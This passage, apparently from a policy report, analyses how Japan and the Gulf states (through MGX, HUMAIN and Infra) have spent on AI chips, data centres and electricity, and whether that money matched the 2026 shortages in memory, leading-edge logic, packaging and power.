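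Fear of losing access to Taiwan explains some things that a missing piece doesn't. Rapidus's golden share and METI's stated goals of "autonomy" and "indispensability" are about what foreign states could do to Japan, and what Japan could do in return. But a government worried only about Taiwan might have put all its leading-edge money into TSMC's Japanese factories, since TSMC is far more likely to succeed. By backing Rapidus as well, Japan is insuring itself against depending on TSMC. Both projects provide little insurance. TSMC's 6,000 wafers a month in Kumamoto would replace only a little of what Taiwan makes, and Rapidus has yet to show that it can make chips in volume.

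A desire to protect Japan's strength in tools and materials fits the purchases of JSR and Shinko. It also fits the investment in Rapidus to a lesser extent, because a leading-edge customer nearby would help Japanese toolmakers test new machines. But it can't explain why the state would spend ¥2.6 trillion on a chipmaker when toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron already sell to TSMC and Samsung.

The missing piece and the fear of dependence best explain Japan's chip spending, and AI explains fairly little of it. Rapidus dates from 2022, and its founders and the ministry were planning to rebuild a chip industry that Japan had largely lost since the 1980s, when it had about half the world market. They have since gained a better argument for the factory in AI. The clearest sign of a new belief about AI is the ¥387.3 billion for robot models, because the ministry had never before given models anything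 like that share. But Sanae Takaichi became prime minister shortly before that budget, promising large state investment, so her priorities could also explain it.

In the table, "up to" marks the maximum subsidy METI has approved. The research programme covers several categories, and its funding for Rapidus is in the first row.

| Category | Budgeted or approved by late 2026 | Planned, or outside the framework |
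|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic fabs | About ¥2.6 trillion for Rapidus; up to ¥732 billion for TSMC's second Kumamoto factory, final sum undecided | About ¥300 billion in contracts and ¥400 billion in shares for Rapidus, fiscal 2027–29; loan guarantees |
| Memory | Up to about ¥960 billion for Kioxia and Micron, estimated | None identified |
| Mature-chip fabs | Up to ¥476 billion for TSMC's first Kumamoto factory | Support for sensors and other older chips promised, no amount |
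| Tools, materials and design software | ¥131 billion for shared design and manufacturing facilities; part of the research programme | About ¥900 billion buyout of JSR, partly with loans |
| Packaging and optical links | Part of the research programme | About ¥700 billion buyout of Shinko Electric, partly with loans and partners' money |
| Data centres and electricity | Subsidies and guarantees for AI computing, no total | None identified |
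| Models, AI firms, research and talent | ¥387 billion for robot models; GENIAC; ¥66 billion for energy-saving and edge AI chips | More than ¥1 trillion for AI promised, partly overlapping |
| Safety, evaluation and security | None identified in the framework | The AI Safety Institute at the IPA |

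## What have the Gulf states paid for?

The Gulf states have mostly bought shares in other countries' AI companies, whereas Japan is paying to create a leading-edge chipmaker at home. Since 2025 the Gulf states have also begun building their own data centres, largely to rent to foreign customers.

Much of the difference arises because the Gulf states have savings from oil and gas, plenty of energy and little chip industry to protect. They also spend through funds meant to earn a return and gain some influence, so a Gulf purchase is weaker evidence of a perceived shortage than a grant of the same size.

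### The vehicles

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates, invests through three main vehicles. Mubadala is a general state investment fund with about $385 billion, and G42 is an AI company that Mubadala backs. The two founded MGX in 2024 to invest in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs MGX, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, as Dina reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026). Because he is responsible for both the portfolio and national security, outsiders can hardly separate MGX's commercial motives from its strategic ones.

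Mubadala also owns most of GlobalFoundries, which it helped create in 2009 from AMD's factories. American, French, German and Japanese support for the company therefore partly benefits an Emirati state fund.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) set up an AI company called HUMAIN in May 2025. HUMAIN builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model. It can also borrow from the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender.

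The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in 2025. That December, its new AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield to build AI infrastructure. The Kuwait Investment Authority joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a group led by BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX that buys and builds data centres. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026 that the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds were also putting billions of dollars into SpaceX's stock market listing.

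### MGX's portfolio

MGX closed its first fund on July 1, 2026, with $49 billion. Its target had been $45 billion, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Dina reports that the money came from sovereign wealth funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi had never raised this much money from outsiders.

Investors have committed the $49 billion to MGX, which will draw on it over several years, so the figure does not measure what the UAE government has spent. 卜 reports in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* that MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year. Outside investors also limit what MGX can do for the state, because a foreign pension fund has no reason to accept a lower return so that Abu Dhabi can build up an industry.

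By July the fund had backed 14 companies. The table shows MGX's main disclosed investments in AI developers and software companies since the start of 2026. The amounts come from Ya Libnan and from Varghese (2026), *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, and cover whole funding rounds, not just MGX's share.

| Company | MGX's role | Whole round |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Joined, January | $20 billion |
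| Anthropic | Co-led, February | $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion |
| OpenAI | Co-led, March | $122 billion |
| Anthropic | Joined, May | $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion |
| Databricks, which helps companies build AI on their own data | Joined, reviewed by the board in October | $5 billion |
| Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-design company | Joined, November | $5 billion |

The four rounds for AI labs add up to $237 billion, almost five times the size of MGX's fund, so other investors must have provided most of the money. Counting the full rounds as Gulf AI spending would greatly overstate it.

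MGX has also bought into chips and data centres. In 2025 it joined the American investment firm Silver Lake in buying 51 percent of Altera, a programmable-chip designer that Intel had wholly owned. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *MGX* lists the deal. With BlackRock's infrastructure arm and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, MGX bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company, and the buyers have since committed another $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral plan up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Mistral will get priority access. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* names two more data-centre investments, Khazna of Abu Dhabi and Vantage of the United States.

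Some holdings have little to do with any AI bottleneck. MGX put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and has a share in TikTok's American business, as Nagraj reports in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026).

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE's largest project at home is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. G42 is building it, and American cloud companies are supposed to run much of the computing. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco joined G42 in the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. Of that gigawatt, 200 megawatts are due in 2026.

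The campus has an announced capacity of 5 gigawatts, compared with HUMAIN's highest target of 3 gigawatts for all of Saudi Arabia by 2030. American companies will probably pay for many of the processors, since they intend to use them, so the state's own spending could be much smaller than the size of the campus suggests.

### HUMAIN's plans

HUMAIN has quickly raised its target for data centre capacity. In September 2026 it was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). By November it was aiming for 3 gigawatts by 2030. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia, including those not used for AI, had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, so HUMAIN alone would have to build more than six times that in under five years.

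It has arranged much less so far. In October HUMAIN announced an expanded partnership with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 processors, but gave no contract value, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The full 84 megawatts would be less than 3 percent of the 2030 target. The first processors were due in late 2026 and the rest in 2027.

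On November 1, 2026, the state oil company Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of HUMAIN, leaving PIF with 51 percent. Aramco committed about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets, according to the announcement reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The cash goes into HUMAIN, so it is new money for data centres. But the Saudi state also owns nearly all of Aramco, so the deal moved money from one state body to another and didn't reduce the state's exposure.

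### What did Infra's loans to HUMAIN pay for?

On November 8, a week after the Aramco deal, Infra agreed to lend HUMAIN up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million). The amounts and purposes below come from CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026).

| | Processors | Grid connections |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loan | 1.1 billion riyals | 1.4 billion riyals |
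| Share of the money | 44% | 56% |
| Computing capacity served | About 25 megawatts | Up to 1,000 megawatts |
| Loan per megawatt | 44 million riyals | 1.4 million riyals |

Infra's spending suggests that it considers processors and electricity about equally urgent, but it is paying for 40 times as much grid capacity as computing capacity. The spending shows how much Infra can lose if the project fails, while the capacities show how far ahead HUMAIN is building each part.

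The gap arises because the processors cost about 31 times as much per megawatt as the grid loan. Filling the whole gigawatt at the same cost per megawatt would take 44 billion riyals ($11.7 billion), and the grid loan would then be only 3 percent of the total. The 56 percent share reflects the order of HUMAIN's purchases more than any judgement about which matters most.

HUMAIN has good reasons to build grid connections before buying processors, even if electricity isn't its bottleneck. Substations and transmission lines take years to build and last for decades, and one large connection is cheaper to build than forty small ones. Processors lose value within a few years, so buying them before customers arrive would be wasteful. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets the loans as a bet that the bottleneck will move from chips to grid connections.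 That is possible, but a company that expected enough power and doubted it could find customers would also build in this order.

The cost of processors also shows how much money HUMAIN still needs. At 44 million riyals per megawatt, Aramco's cash would equip about 225 megawatts. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates one building contract at $1 billion for 100 megawatts, which adds $10 million per megawatt. Processors and buildings for 3 gigawatts would therefore cost roughly $65 billion, 25 times what Aramco is putting in this year. This is a crude estimate, since the loan may not cover the full price of the processors and prices will change by 2030.

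Infra has signed these loans, so they count as committed up to their ceilings. Nexithon Technologies notes that neither side has disclosed how much HUMAIN has drawn, the interest rate or the repayment period. So the subsidy in the loans is unknown. The loans replace a little over half of a non-binding framework from January 2026, worth up to 4.5 billion riyals for 250 megawatts, so adding the two would count the same plans twice.

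### Do American licences steer the money?

Every data centre in the Gulf depends on American processors, and the US government decides who gets them. This gives the Gulf states a reason to spend in the United States that is unrelated to which input is scarce. When the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus, the White House said the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. UAE Preferred's *UAE's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Anchored in US AI Ecosystem* reports that MGX plans to put up to 80 percent of its portfolio into projects in the United States.

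G42 may go further and give up control. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that its executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Hancock explains that a sale might be worthwhile because the rules of July 2026 let G42 buy advanced chips without a licence only until 2027, and it would have to change its structure to keep that access for longer. Selling control of the country's leading AI company would be a significant loss for a government that wants its own AI industry, so the talks are better evidence than any funding round that Abu Dhabi sees chip access as a limit. But the talks were preliminary, and G42 may simply want the money.

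Saudi Arabia still needs a licence for each shipment. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, an advisory firm, told *Fortune* that HUMAIN is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like the one G42 has. Licences also come with security conditions, which Gulf companies have to pay to meet.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared HUMAIN and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors each. If HUMAIN's newer order is a guide, 25 megawatts holds about 8,000 processors, so Infra's loan covers far fewer chips than the United States had already cleared HUMAIN to buy. This suggests that something other than licences, probably money or customers, was holding HUMAIN back at that point.

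The UAE also seems to have earned its easier access partly through defence cooperation. A headline on MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's site links the relaxation to the country's support during the Iran conflict, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* attributes it to ties in defence, investment and AI. MGX bought more Anthropic shares when the company went public in November. If its investments in American labs were mainly a payment for licences, it should have slowed down after July. This is only weak evidence, because MGX still needs licences and Washington can change the rules again.

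### Selling electricity as computing power

A country with cheap energy can export it as computing, which is much easier to send across an ocean than electricity. HUMAIN says it wants to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI, and its grid loan fits that plan. On this reading, the Gulf states are spending on electricity because they have an advantage in it, whereas an American or European government that paid for power plants would more likely be trying to relieve a shortage.

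Cheap electricity is only a modest advantage, however. Infra wants the data centres it finances to use no more than about 1.4 megawatts in total for each megawatt of computing. At that limit, if Saudi power cost $30 per megawatt-hour less than power elsewhere, an invented but generous figure, a customer would save about $1.8 million over five years for each megawatt of computing. That is less than a tenth of the roughly $22 million that the processors and the building cost. The Gulf's ability to connect a large site quickly is probably a better selling point, if builders in other countries still have to wait for power.

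It also needs customers, and so far it has few. HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt are building a data centre at Oxagon, an industrial city in the north-west, where the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News*. Another 50 megawatts of the Nvidia order is for an American customer that HUMAIN hasn't named (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Together these come to about a tenth of the gigawatt that the new grid connections could serve. The November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies also closes off a group of large buyers, unless Washington grants licences.

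HUMAIN's venture capital plans suggest that it worries about finding enough customers. It has outlined a $10 billion fund for AI companies abroad, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says it will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to set up a workforce in the country. If HUMAIN already had enough customers, it wouldn't need to invest in companies to get more. The workforce option suggests that skilled people are scarce too. Aramco and PIF have both promised to contribute staff, which would help HUMAIN but would not add to the number of AI engineers in Saudi Arabia.

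State money is also getting tighter. Kurt Davis Jr of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal told *Fortune* that PIF has explicitly asked the companies it owns to draw less on the state. HUMAIN is therefore looking for outside capital. It hopes to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. It also wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors for 250 megawatts of data centres, which could later grow to 1 gigawatt (Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026)). In 2025 AirTrunk, a data-centre company owned by Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, agreed to work with HUMAIN on an initial investment of about $3 billion (Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025)).

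Private investors have no interest in Saudi prestige, so if they pay for most of the 3 gigawatts, they must expect customers. If they don't, the state will have to pay for it or build much less. The war between the United States and Iran has made that choice harder by adding a risk that investors in Texas or France don't face, though HUMAIN says it is still on schedule.

### A seat in the labs, or a good investment?

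Abu Dhabi could also be buying into leading labs because it doubts that it can build one. It has funded language models at home, but training one that competes with the best would take more researchers than it is likely to attract. By May 2026, MGX had invested in OpenAI five more times after its first purchase, which Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026) describes as a sign of conviction in the company. A government with such a stake can expect to meet the lab's leaders and perhaps hear about their plans early.

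MGX can't expect much control over the labs it invests in. If it had put its entire $49 billion into Anthropic at the May valuation, it would have owned about 5 percent. A shareholder of that size can't tell a lab what to build or demand access to a model that the lab, or the US government, wants to withhold. MGX has also bought into three competitors, which makes sense for an investor that doesn't know who will win but gives it less influence over each of them. The stakes could still help the UAE's data centres. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, and a lab that already knows an investor may be more willing to rent computing power from a company in that investor's country.

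The investments have done very well financially. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that its Anthropic shares were worth about $20 billion more than it had paid for them, based on the price on November 19. This paper gain is twice what MGX reportedly plans to invest in a year. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's MGX secures $50B for AI investments* describes the fund as part of an effort to diversify the economy away from oil, and MGX's stakes in a cryptocurrency exchange and a social network fit that description. A fund with this aim would buy the same shares whether or not AI had a bottleneck.

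The Gulf states' money probably added little to the world's AI capacity. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Ya Libnan, and Anthropic's public offering drew orders for nearly seven times the shares available. If MGX had stayed away, other investors would almost certainly have bought the shares it took. It is less certain that state money replaced private money in Saudi Arabia, where private investors have yet to show that they would build on the scale HUMAIN wants.

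Diversification explains MGX's portfolio best, and American licences probably explain why so much of it is in the United States. The data centres at home are stronger evidence of what the Gulf governments believe, because a grid connection in Riyadh is much harder to sell than shares in OpenAI. These data centres suggest that both governments see energy as their main advantage and processors as the input they can't secure without Washington's help. HUMAIN's behaviour also suggests a more immediate worry, that it won't find enough customers.

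The table separates investments abroad from spending at home. It groups Altera with AI firms because Altera designs chips but doesn't make them, and it counts Infra's loan for processors under data centres.

| Category | Investments abroad | Spending at home |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic fabs | None among the deals above | None among the deals above |
| Memory | None among the deals above | None among the deals above |
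| Mature-chip fabs | Mubadala's majority stake in GlobalFoundries | None among the deals above |
| Tools, materials and design software | None among the deals above | None among the deals above |
| Packaging and optical links | Some of GlobalFoundries' work | None among the deals above |
| Data centres and electricity | MGX's shares in Aligned, Vantage and the French campus; Kuwait's share in the AI Infrastructure Partnership | 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, announced; 9.9 billion riyals from Aramco for HUMAIN, committed; up to 2.5 billion riyals in loans from Infra, committed; Qai's $20 billion venture, announced, possibly partly abroad |
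| Models, AI firms, research and talent | MGX's shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX (including xAI), Databricks, Isomorphic Labs and Altera; Qatar's in Anthropic | HUMAIN's ALLaM model; its planned $10 billion venture fund, mostly for companies abroad |
| Safety, evaluation and security | None directly; MGX says the May round for Anthropic supports safety research | None among the deals above, apart from the cost of meeting licence conditions |

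## Did the money go to what was actually scarce?

Only some of the money went to what was scarce. The United States and Japan have funded both memory, the scarcest input in late 2026, and leading-edge logic, the next scarcest. Governments have put far less into packaging, which was the scarcest input two years earlier, and little into the electrical equipment that data-centre builders wait longest for. Some of these mismatches are reasonable, because the scarcest input has changed faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

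### Memory

The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks the chip market because the number of servers built determines how much power data centres use. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. AI is the main cause, because a gigabyte of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips takes up three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Every production line that switches to HBM therefore leaves less memory for everyone else.

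DRAM prices kept rising through 2026. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) puts the increase for ordinary DRAM at 93 to 98 percent in the first quarter. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing the research firm Counterpoint, reports that DRAM makers' third-quarter revenue was 369 percent higher than a year before, although they had shipped only about 4 percent more. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high. The increases are now getting smaller. The quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) imply that DRAM will cost 8 to 31 percent more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

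Manufacturers have also promised much of their future output. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). The company expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

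Order books probably exaggerate the shortage. SK Hynix gains if its customers believe that memory will stay scarce, and customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. TrendForce found that American cloud companies built up stocks of DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 because they couldn't get enough ordinary processors to finish their servers. Manufacturers are also holding back shipments. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. But customers have been paying these prices, which is stronger evidence of a shortage than their orders are.

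TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies will raise capital spending by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027, but spending on everything except memory would fall from $105 to $95. The whole increase in 2027 would therefore go to memory, and much of it would just pay for higher prices.

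### Packaging and leading-edge logic

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. The four big American chip designers were then buying nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. Epoch AI estimates that over 2025 as a whole they used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Phones and PCs used most of the remaining wafers, so an AI company that wanted more could outbid a phone maker. It couldn't do that for packaging or HBM, because hardly anyone else was buying them.

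TSMC responded quickly, raising its packaging capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, from the technology newsletter TechSoda, cites TrendForce's estimate that capacity will reach 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026, cutting the shortfall from about 20 percent to about 10 percent within the year. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027 and waits of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment.

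CoWoS capacity is still scarce. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that the company could still raise prices considerably.

Leading-edge logic became a serious bottleneck in 2026, when the main AI accelerators all moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. It also estimated that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for two years, because it first had to build more cleanrooms (the dust-free halls that hold the machines). TSMC was slow to expand, and its capital spending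 passed its previous peak only in 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that both the 3- and 2-nanometre processes were still in short supply.

Smartphones are the main source of wafers that could be redirected to AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Those processors would need high-bandwidth memory, which is also in short supply.

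Even chips made with older processes are getting harder to buy. Chen (2026) reports in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that foundries using these processes were raising prices by July 2026 because of AI demand.

### Electricity

Builders wait longest for electricity. The IEA puts the average wait for a transformer at two to three years, for a gas turbine at around five, and for a grid connection at five to ten in many places. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. A developer who orders a turbine now may not get it until late 2031.

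The queues are a poor measure of the shortage. In Texas, data centres and other large users had asked to connect 63 gigawatts by December 2024 and more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026, though the state's demand has never exceeded 85 gigawatts. Most of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places and build in few of them. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* gives a worldwide figure of more than 2,500 gigawatts, which has the same problem and also includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries waiting to connect.

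Some developers are building their own gas plants instead of waiting for the grid. These plants need the same scarce turbines, and the IEA estimates that they need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Public opposition is another limit. It blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and a subsidy for chips or power plants would not have helped them.

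### Staff and customers

The evidence on staff is much thinner. It consists mostly of individual cases, such as the lack of equipment installers that delayed TSMC's first Phoenix factory, and forecasts by industry groups and ministries that want more training. An IEA survey found that energy companies see a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to AI, but this limits their use of AI, not the building of it. Staff may well be as scarce as transformers, but there is no price or waiting time that would show it.

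Demand is better documented. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75 percent in 2026. The big AI developers reported that their revenue had grown fivefold in a year. Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster of processors, and none had one to spare.

Investors are less sure that the shortage will last. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half from their mid-year peak, and the Bank of Korea warned that the country's exports could be up to $100 billion below earlier forecasts if American technology companies cut back. The shortage could end quickly because it depends on the spending plans of a few companies.

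Intel, Rapidus, HUMAIN and Europe's gigafactories all have trouble finding customers despite a worldwide shortage. The shortage is of proven chips from TSMC and SK Hynix and of computing power that is available now, and a factory that might produce something similar in 2028 doesn't meet that need. But the shortage could still save some of these projects. Chiam and colleagues expect customers who can't get enough from TSMC to look at Intel and Samsung, and Samsung has already won orders for some of Tesla's chips.

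### The ranking

The table ranks the six physical categories by how scarce they were in late 2026 for a buyer not subject to export controls. A government funds a category "heavily" if at least a fifth of its factory awards, its disclosed deals or the money it has set aside goes there. For the Gulf states, the table counts only domestic spending.

| Category, scarcest first | Evidence of scarcity in 2026 | Funded heavily by | Smaller sums from |
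|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Average DRAM price about 4.5 times that of a year earlier; SK Hynix sold out through 2029 | United States (22% of factory awards) | Japan (about 15%); China's earlier fund phases |
| Leading-edge logic fabs | 3- and 2-nanometre capacity short; TSMC can't meet demand before about 2028 | United States (61%); Japan (about half); China (SMIC South) | EU, until Intel withdrew |
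| Data centres and electricity | Waits of 2–3 years for transformers, about 5 for turbines, 5–10 for many grid connections | Gulf states; United States, with Japan's money | EU (gigafactories, mostly not yet funded) |
| Packaging and optical links | Shortfall of about 10% expected by the end of the year | None | United States (2% of factory awards, more of the newer research money); EU (10%); China |
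| Tools, materials and design software | Waits of 7–9 months for packaging equipment | China (¥71 billion set aside) | Japan; United States (4%) |
| Mature-chip fabs | Prices rising since mid-2026 | EU (87%); China (Hua Hong) | United States (12%); Japan (7%) |

The order is debatable. Electricity would come first by waiting time alone, but it is third here because the wait varies so much by place, and because Chiam and colleagues think chips, rather than power, now hold back the largest builders. The order is completely different for China, where HBM and the tools to make it are now far scarcer than elsewhere. Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before American controls closed that market.

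The newest American and Chinese investments match the shortages best. Most of the money in the Commerce Department's July 2026 letters would go to packaging, optical links and memory. The first disclosed investment by China's Phase III was in a company whose bonding machines future HBM will probably need. But these sums are small relative to the shortages. Kepler's $245 million for new AI memory is less than 1 percent of the $30 billion that SK Hynix alone is spending on capacity this year, and Kepler's technology is still in development.

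China's funds also have good reason to ignore data centres. The IEA notes that senior Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against overbuilding them, and that developers there have recently cancelled many projects.

Europe's factory money is the clearest mismatch, since most of it goes to the least scarce category. Some of it may still help AI, because about a quarter of the aid is for silicon-carbide and other power chips. Electronics360 reports that data centres increasingly use these chips to manage electricity, and the IEA expects the power needs of AI servers to strain the supply of such parts. The gigafactories' problem is securing HBM. If each of their 600,000 accelerators uses as much power as those HUMAIN has ordered, together they will use about 1.9 gigawatts. That is more than 7 percent of the AI server capacity that the world's HBM output can support in a year,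 and a promise to buy computing time in 2028 doesn't reserve any HBM.

In the United States, the mismatch between funding and scarcity is in electricity. Japan's $73 billion for nuclear and gas-fired plants looks like a response to a power shortage, but new gas plants have to join the existing queue for turbines. Funding turbine and transformer factories would do more to shorten the wait, but none of the programmes described so far does this.

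A government might also be right not to fund the scarcest input, because scarcity makes its producers profitable enough to pay for their own factories. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. It plans to return about $75 billion to shareholders this year, more than twice what it is spending on new capacity, and Epoch AI reports that customers have also offered to pay for its production lines. Public money for memory would therefore displace a lot of private money. SK Hynix is short of finished buildings, and a grant won't speed up their construction.

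### Factories are slower than shortages

It takes about two years to bring a new chip factory into operation, according to the IEA, and often longer for a subsidised one. TSMC's second Phoenix factory is taking more than four years from announcement to mass production. A government that promised money in 2022 was reacting to the shortage of 2020–21, when carmakers couldn't get simple chips. ChatGPT didn't exist when Congress passed the CHIPS Act or when Japan approved its subsidy for TSMC's first Kumamoto plant, so it makes no sense to judge those decisions as bad forecasts of AI demand.

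It also makes little sense to credit governments for the investments that turned out well. America's awards for leading-edge chipmaking look far-sighted now that 3-nanometre wafers are scarce, but Congress funded them mostly because it was worried about depending on Asia.

Later decisions are fairer to judge. The Commerce Department was still signing final factory awards in January 2025, when everyone in the industry knew about AI and packaging was the tightest limit. Packaging got 2 percent of the money. But officials needed to plan for what would be scarce when the factories opened, in 2027 or later, and TSMC may have caught up on packaging by then.

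The main bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during 2025. By March 2026 leading-edge wafers were short too, and by the summer cloud companies were short of ordinary server processors. A subsidised factory can help only if the shortage outlasts its construction. A memory plant begun in early 2026 would open in early 2028. If the shortage lasts until 2030, as SK Hynix expects, the plant would have at least two good years. If it ends in late 2027, the earliest date the IEA suggests, the plant would open in a falling market. SK Hynix is itself hedging against this by building the shells of new factories early, but opening the cleanrooms in stages and installing machines only as demand requires.

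China's Phase III runs until 2039. A fund with that much time is better suited to limits that take ten or fifteen years to relieve, such as grid connections and trained engineers, than to whichever input is short this year. Most funds have spent very little on grid connections or engineers, and Infra's loan for HUMAIN's grid connections is one of the few exceptions.

A long-lived fund could also keep part of its money uncommitted, or let recipients change their plans. In October 2026, for example, Japan let TSMC switch its second Kumamoto plant to 3-nanometre chips, which are in short supply. China's Phase III has disclosed few investments so far, so it probably still has plenty of room to respond to shortages, though this is more likely due to caution than strategy.

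### Is today's scarcity the wrong test?

Officials could object that much of this money is insurance against being cut off, for instance by a blockade of Taiwan, so it doesn't matter whether an input is scarce today.

Helium supports this objection. Chipmakers need the gas for cooling and have no real substitute for it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict damaged its plants, and the IEA reports a temporary loss of about that much supply. Taiwan and South Korea had been buying more than half of their helium from the Gulf. A ranking of scarce inputs in 2025 would probably not have included it. Manufacturers have kept going with stocks and other suppliers, so a stockpile can sometimes protect against a shortage more cheaply than a factory.

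Spending on an input that a foreign state can cut off is justified as insurance if the domestic source would be large enough to matter. China's funding for tools fits this case best, since foreign governments have already cut off part of the supply. Insurance also explains the American awards to TSMC and Micron, Japan's support for memory plants and, for carmakers, Europe's Dresden factory. Japan's two leading-edge projects, Rapidus and TSMC's second Kumamoto plant, are too unproven or too small to give much protection.

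Insurance has to cover the whole supply chain, however. Processors made in Phoenix would be of little use during a blockade of Taiwan if they still had to be packaged there. The small share of American funding that went to packaging is therefore harder to defend as insurance than as a response to shortage, because private companies can be trusted to expand packaging but not necessarily in the United States. The Amkor and SK hynix plants will fill part of the gap in domestic packaging.

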